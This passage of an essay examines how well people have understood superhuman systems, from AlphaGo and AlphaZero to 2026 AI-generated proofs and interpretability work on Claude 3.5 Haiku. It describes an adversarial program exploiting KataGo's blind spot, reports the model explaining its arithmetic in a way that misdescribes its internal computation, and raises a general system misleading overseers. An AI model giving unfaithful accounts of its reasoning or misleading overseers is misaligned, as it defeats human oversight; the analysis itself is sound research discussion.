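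More importantly, the labels record what experts prefer, not which research would succeed. If a model judged proposals better than any human, it would sometimes be right when it disagreed with the experts, and the test would count those answers as mistakes. Researchers could check which judgment was right by carrying out both proposals in a pair and comparing the results, but that might take months for each pair, and they would still have to judge which results were more valuable.

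## What people have understood of systems that surpass them

Chess programs have been stronger than any human since the early 2000s, and Go programs since 2016 or 2017. In 2026 AI systems proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. None of these systems is a superintelligence, but each was better than everyone at something, so people's experience with them is the closest thing to direct evidence of how well humans could understand a greater mind. People could often do only some of four things: predict what the system did, check it, explain it afterwards and learn from it.

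### Move 37

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google DeepMind, played five games of Go against Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world. Go players take turns placing stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, and each tries to surround more of the board than the other. On move 37 of the second game, AlphaGo put a stone on the fifth line from the edge, diagonally next to one of Lee's stones on the fourth line.

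Professionals had long taught that stones on the third line secure territory along the side and stones on the fourth build influence towards the centre. Pressing an opponent down from the fifth line lets him take territory along the fourth, which most professionals thought gave away too much. When AlphaGo played such a move against Lee, one commentator at first took it for a mistake, and Lee spent more than ten minutes on his reply. One of AlphaGo's networks, trained to predict human moves, put the chance of a human playing there at about one in 10,000.

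AlphaGo won the game, and professionals soon worked out what the move had done. It gave up some territory at the side but supported AlphaGo's other stones and strengthened its position in the centre. Fan Hui, a professional who had lost to AlphaGo the previous autumn, said it was not a human move and called it beautiful. Almost nobody would have predicted the move, but strong players could follow an explanation of it.

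Human explanations of AlphaGo's moves may still be wrong. AlphaGo chose its moves by combining its networks' estimates with a search through many continuations, and nothing in that process had to match what Go teachers call influence. A commentator who already knows that a move led to a win can nearly always find something good to say about it. A better test of an explanation is whether it helps people find good moves of their own.

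In the fourth game, Lee in turn played a move that AlphaGo had rated as very unlikely, about as improbable as its own move 37. He won that game but lost the match four games to one.

### Go before and after AlphaGo

Shin and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, tested whether professional Go players had learned anything from superhuman programs. For each of more than 5.8 million moves that professionals played between 1950 and 2021, they had a superhuman program estimate the player's chance of winning after that move and after the move the program would have played. The smaller the difference, the better the human's decision.

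Professional Go players made significantly better decisions after AlphaGo's victory. They also played more moves not seen in earlier games, and these new moves tended to be better than the new moves played before the victory. Shin and colleagues conclude that people picked up ideas from machines, which led them to further ideas of their own.

The study used a Go program to judge play, so a player who had memorised a program's usual openings would score well without understanding them. Memorisation probably explains some of the improvement. But a game of Go soon reaches a position that nobody has seen before, and a player who knew only memorised moves would not know what to play. The study also compares one period with another, so it cannot rule out other causes, such as better training. The timing still makes AI the obvious explanation.

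### Four grandmasters and AlphaZero

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, tried to teach people something specific that a machine knew. AlphaZero, another DeepMind program, had learned chess only by playing against itself, so it might have ideas that no human had thought of. The experiment had four stages:

1. The researchers compared the network's internal activity on lines of play that AlphaZero preferred with its activity on lines it rejected. They looked for a pattern of activity that separated the two, and treated each such pattern as a candidate concept.
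2. They kept a concept only if it seemed to be missing from human games, and if a weaker version of the network could learn it from examples.
3. Four top grandmasters tried to solve positions that illustrated the concepts, and then saw what AlphaZero would have played.
4. The grandmasters tried new positions that illustrated the same concepts.

All four did better on the new positions. Schut and colleagues conclude that AlphaZero's knowledge may go beyond what humans know but is "ultimately not beyond human grasp".

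This experiment doesn't support such a general conclusion. Even if the lesson had no effect and each player was equally likely to do better or worse the second time, all four would have improved about one time in sixteen. Every player had the lesson, so nobody knows how much they would have improved from practice alone. The researchers had also discarded the concepts that the weaker network could not learn, and those may be the ones that humans could not learn either.

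The grandmasters learned the concepts from examples rather than explanations. Someone who can find the right move in an unfamiliar position has learned something general, even without a name for it. But a player relying on trained instinct may not understand why the move is right. Players can partly make up for this by calculating what would happen after the other moves.

### Right moves without reasons

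Programmers have solved chess completely for positions with few pieces. The tables that hold the solutions give the best result from every position with up to seven pieces on the board, counting the two kings. The method works backwards from the end of the game:

1. Mark every position in which a player is checkmated as lost for that player.
2. Mark a position as won if the player to move can reach a position that is lost for the opponent.
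3. Mark a position as lost if every legal move leads to a position that is won for the opponent.
4. Repeat the second and third steps until they mark nothing new. All the remaining positions are draws.

Researchers in Moscow completed the seven-piece chess endgame tables in 2012, covering more than 400 trillion positions. In one ending, with a queen and knight against a rook, bishop and knight, the stronger side may need 517 moves to force the first decisive capture. The moves are certainly correct, but long stretches of them seem to make no progress. The chess writer Tim Krabbé played through a shorter win of this kind, of 262 moves, and compared it to learning the meaning of life in Estonian. He thought a grandmaster would understand the moves no better than a beginner.

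People have done better with smaller chess endgame tables. In the late 1970s the grandmaster Walter Browne bet that he could win with a queen against a computer that defended perfectly with a rook. He had fifty moves, and the position could be won in 31. The computer kept separating its rook from its king, which textbooks advised against, and Browne failed. After about two weeks of study he tried again and succeeded on his fiftieth move. The grandmaster John Nunn later wrote books of practical advice drawn from five-piece tables.

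The longest seven-piece wins in chess are the best existing example of correct decisions that experts cannot explain. But they come from a table of stored results, not from a mind with a plan that people fail to grasp. Nobody knows whether the wins follow unnoticed patterns that a greater mind could see and perhaps teach. If they don't, the two-hundredth move is right only because of the enormous tree of variations that follows it, and a superintelligence would have nothing more to understand than a grandmaster does, as with a list of random coin tosses.

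### Beating the program without playing well

People sometimes understand a stronger system's weaknesses better than its strengths. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) describes a program trained only to defeat KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. The program won more than 97 per cent of its games, although it did not play Go well. It got KataGo to form a ring of stones and then slowly surrounded the ring, which KataGo did not defend until it was too late.

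Humans could learn the trick. In 2023 Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur and one of the researchers, won 14 of 15 games against a top program running KataGo, without a computer's help. Based on Elo ratings, an amateur would have had almost no chance, but the ratings didn't predict this result because KataGo earned its rating against opponents who were trying to play good Go.

This weakens the idea that observers can be sure of a stronger agent's success even when they cannot predict its moves. They can be sure only if the agent has no serious weakness that its opponent knows about. Wang and colleagues found that KataGo's weakness persisted in versions trained to resist the attack. However, another program discovered the attack, so the case does not show that people can find such weaknesses unaided.

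### The theorems of 2026

Mathematics is a better test than games because its results are supposed to come with reasons. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, covering 372 open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the model had worked on about 4,000 problems. The model fully solved 63 per cent of the 372 and settled special cases of another 27 per cent.

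Even people who followed AI closely had not foreseen the model's solutions. Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026) collects mathematicians' first responses to them. One mathematician, Xiaolei Wu, found that the model had solved almost all the major open problems in his field, group theory. He had expected this, but perhaps a year later.

Checking the results was easier than predicting them, but it was not automatic. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about formal mathematics, says around 45 per cent of the papers came with code in Lean, a proof-checking language. OpenAI withdrew three papers over a sign error, and none of them had Lean code. Leech and colleagues count 14 other papers that needed repairs, and they call this normal for research mathematics.

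For about 38 of the 290 results with code, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is only a corollary in the paper. Someone still has to read the statements to know what the computer has checked.

The company Axiom Math used AI to check a proof that humans had already written, the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) puts the original proof at roughly 15,000 pages, in more than 500 articles by about 100 mathematicians. Axiom's staff directed dozens of AI agents, which translated the proof into 43.1 million lines of Lean in 24 days. The work exposed 34 noteworthy places where the published argument needed a repair or a different route.

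Reading the code at one line a second, without sleeping, would take about 500 days. But the human proof was already too long for most mathematicians to master, so the AI system gave people firmer grounds for believing the theorem without making it any easier to understand. Even the theorem's statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Xena says its author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all the important ones carefully. He thinks the best evidence that they are right is that Axiom's system could prove the theorem, presumably because a wrong list of groups would make the statement false.

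### A five-page counterexample

Anthropic's most recent result is at the other extreme. A linear operator is a rule that transforms every vector in a space while respecting addition and scaling. An invariant subspace is a space within the first that the operator never moves vectors out of. In a complex space with a finite number of dimensions greater than one, every linear operator has an invariant subspace other than the zero vector alone and the whole space. For decades, mathematicians did not know whether this was also true of every bounded linear operator on an infinite-dimensional Hilbert space, the kind of space used in quantum mechanics.

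On 2 December 2026 Anthropic posted a five-page paper, signed by Claude, that constructs a bounded operator on a Hilbert space with no nontrivial invariant subspace. Matemáticas y sus fronteras' *¿Ha resuelto una inteligencia artificial el problema del subespacio invariante?* (2026) reports that an internal model found the proof on 14 November, and that Anthropic's researchers then read it, confirmed it and helped improve the writing. In 2013 the mathematicians Carl Cowen and Eva Gallardo had announced a proof of the opposite result, that every such operator has a nontrivial invariant subspace, but they withdrew it when someone found a gap.

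The construction is understandable. The model starts with operators on finite-dimensional spaces that reduce every vector to zero if applied often enough. It extends them to larger and larger spaces and takes the limit. It then proves by contradiction that the limit has no invariant subspace.

*Matemáticas y sus fronteras* also identifies what was new in Claude's approach. While working on the problem, Claude read a construction from one of OpenAI's October results, which had solved an easier version. OpenAI's model used projections to keep the blocks of its operator apart, but Claude linked copies of the same block through small perturbations. Specialists who can say where an idea came from and how it differs from the earlier one have understood a good deal of it.

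Anthropic also published a Lean proof, which differs from the paper in some details. In *GCY's audit of Anthropic's claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026), Go Check Yourself rebuilt the Lean version, ran it through three separate checkers, and confirmed that its statement is the Hilbert-space problem, not an easier one.

Other AI results have been short too. The proof of the cycle double cover conjecture, a question about networks, surprised the mathematician Noga Alon with its brevity, as quoted in *ChatGPT just proved another 50-year-old math conjecture* (Howlett, 2026). A counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, about when one set of polynomials can undo another, is just a list of polynomials. Any mathematician can verify it by hand, according to The Next Web's *An AI just broke an 87-year-old maths problem*. Evidently, people can fail to solve a problem for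 decades even when they are well able to follow its solution.

### Do mathematicians understand the proofs?

Many people say they do not understand systems that surpass them, or do not yet. OpenAI announced in September that it had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Brumfiel (2026), in *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)*, reported that mathematicians were not learning much from the solution. Sanderson (2026), in *If math is more than proof*, explains that this troubles mathematicians because they have always treated a new proof as a sign that somebody understands something new, and a machine can now produce a proof that nobody understands.

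Three weeks before the October release, Cohn complained in *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics* (2026) that AI models are much better at solving problems than at communicating the solutions. He wrote that many of their proofs are cryptic and badly motivated, full of elaborate calculations and needless complications. He said that going through one can be awful, though he hoped it was easier than solving the problem from scratch.

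Cohn is complaining about poor writing, not about ideas that humans cannot grasp. He says that human work often goes through a similar stage, but that people try not to leave it there. His example of a proof that other mathematicians could not fully understand is by a human, Shinichi Mochizuki, who published a claimed proof of the abc conjecture, a statement about whole numbers. If one person's valid proof can baffle other mathematicians, then their failure to understand a proof is not enough to show that a greater intelligence produced it.

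The first reactions to the October papers fit this reading. Henry Wilton, in the Proofs and Prompts collection, thought the quality of the write-ups varied wildly and expected to need months to check and digest the proofs he cared about. But Roman Sauer, who was stunned by the solutions of two very different problems and called them deeply creative, recognised at once that they used one of his own favourite techniques.

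*A partial digestion of the HRT counterexample* (Tao, 2026) shows how a result can be explained after it has been proved. The HRT conjecture says, roughly, that if a function fades away at a distance, no combination of shifted copies of it, some also changed in frequency, can cancel out exactly. Four mathematicians disproved it with AI's help, using twelve copies, and wrote the final argument by hand with a readable overview. Terence Tao then compared the result with earlier ones. Mathematicians had already ruled out counterexamples in which all the shifts lie on a regular grid, and in this one all but one do. Readers can therefore see that it falls just outside the cases where the conjecture holds.

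The main obstacle so far is time. Leech and colleagues report that the October results took an average of about three hours of computing each. If a specialist needed a month to digest each paper, one person would need sixty years to get through all 722. Several hundred specialists could finish in a month or two, but by then there might be thousands more papers. dynomight (2026) points out in *Scattered thoughts on how doing math feels these days* that if doing mathematics includes understanding it, people can go only so fast however good the AI becomes. A speed superintelligence would cause the same difficulty even if people could understand each of its ideas.

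People may also become worse at understanding. In Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), the mathematician Akshay Venkatesh worries that his colleagues will lose direct experience of understanding. If Cohn is right that understanding mathematics deeply requires working through it actively, a generation that left the work to machines might be unable to follow proofs that today's mathematicians can. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) has no doubt that mathematicians would find new uses for the ideas in the 372 results "if and when" they understood them all, which leaves open whether they will.

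### Reading a model from the inside

A person can understand a proof without understanding how a model found it. OpenAI published its prompts and a summary of the model's attempts for only ten of the results, and even a full transcript might not show what happened inside the network. Interpretability researchers try to learn this by studying the network's internal activity directly.

In March 2025 Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic published *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, a study of the small model Claude 3.5 Haiku. They replaced parts of the network with a simpler substitute whose components often correspond to recognisable ideas, and traced which components influenced which. When they asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, components for "Texas" became active on the way to the answer, "Austin". When they swapped in the components for "California", the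 model answered "Sacramento", which is good evidence that it had used "Texas" as an intermediate step in reaching "Austin".

The model's explanations could be wrong. When it added 36 and 59, one set of components estimated the answer while another computed the last digit. When it was asked how it had done the sum, its explanation was the method taught in school, carrying the one. A more capable system might likewise produce an explanation that people could follow but that did not describe how it had reached its answer.

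Lindsey and his colleagues said that their method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even in those cases it captured only part of the computation, and a prompt of a few dozen words could take hours to analyse. The researchers chose the prompts themselves, so the share might well be lower for ordinary prompts. The method would also take far more work to apply to a model that reasons for hours.

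Claude 3.5 Haiku was no better than an educated person at most intellectual tasks, yet its builders could not explain most of what they examined in it. A system can therefore be hard to understand without being more intelligent than people. This makes it less likely that people could read a superintelligence's thoughts, but the difficulty comes from how developers build these systems, not from how intelligent the systems are.

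### From narrow systems to general ones

| | Predict it? | Check it? | Explain it afterwards? | Learn from it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo's move 37 | No | Partly, by analysis | Largely | Yes |
| AlphaZero's chess concepts | No | Partly, by analysis | By example | Probably |
| Longest seven-piece wins | No | Yes | Hardly at all | Very little |
| KataGo's blind spot | Yes, once found | Yes | In outline | Yes |
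| OpenAI's October papers | No | Yes, with complete code | Some so far | Beginning to |
| Invariant subspace counterexample | No | Yes | Yes | Probably |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku's inner workings | Seldom | By experiment | About a quarter of prompts | Not tested |

Of these cases, the endgame tables best support the claim that a greater intelligence would be beyond human comprehension, though there may be nothing in them to comprehend. Move 37 and the invariant subspace counterexample count against the claim, because people could follow both once they saw them, even though they had failed to find them. It is too early to tell which side most of the October papers support, since two months is a short time to digest them.

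These cases are an unrepresentative sample of successes, so they cannot establish what proportion of a system's decisions people could understand. Commentators wrote about move 37 because it was dramatic and turned out to have an explanation. Nobody has tried to explain most of the millions of small preferences that make AlphaZero strong.

Games and mathematics are also settings in which a superior system is unusually easy to understand. A Go program has a known goal and can only place stones on a visible board. The steps of a proof have to follow from one another, and mathematicians chose the problems and invented the language that the models write in. A general system running a company or a research programme would have none of these restrictions, and the people watching might not know its goal. Unlike AlphaGo, it might also have reasons to mislead them.

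Narrow systems, though, may make a greater mind look harder to understand than it would be. AlphaGo and AlphaZero could not answer questions, so people had to work out the reasons for their moves themselves. A general system could define its terms, give examples and try again when a student was confused. Today's models are worse at explaining than at solving problems, but developers have put more effort into getting right answers, which are easier to score than good explanations.
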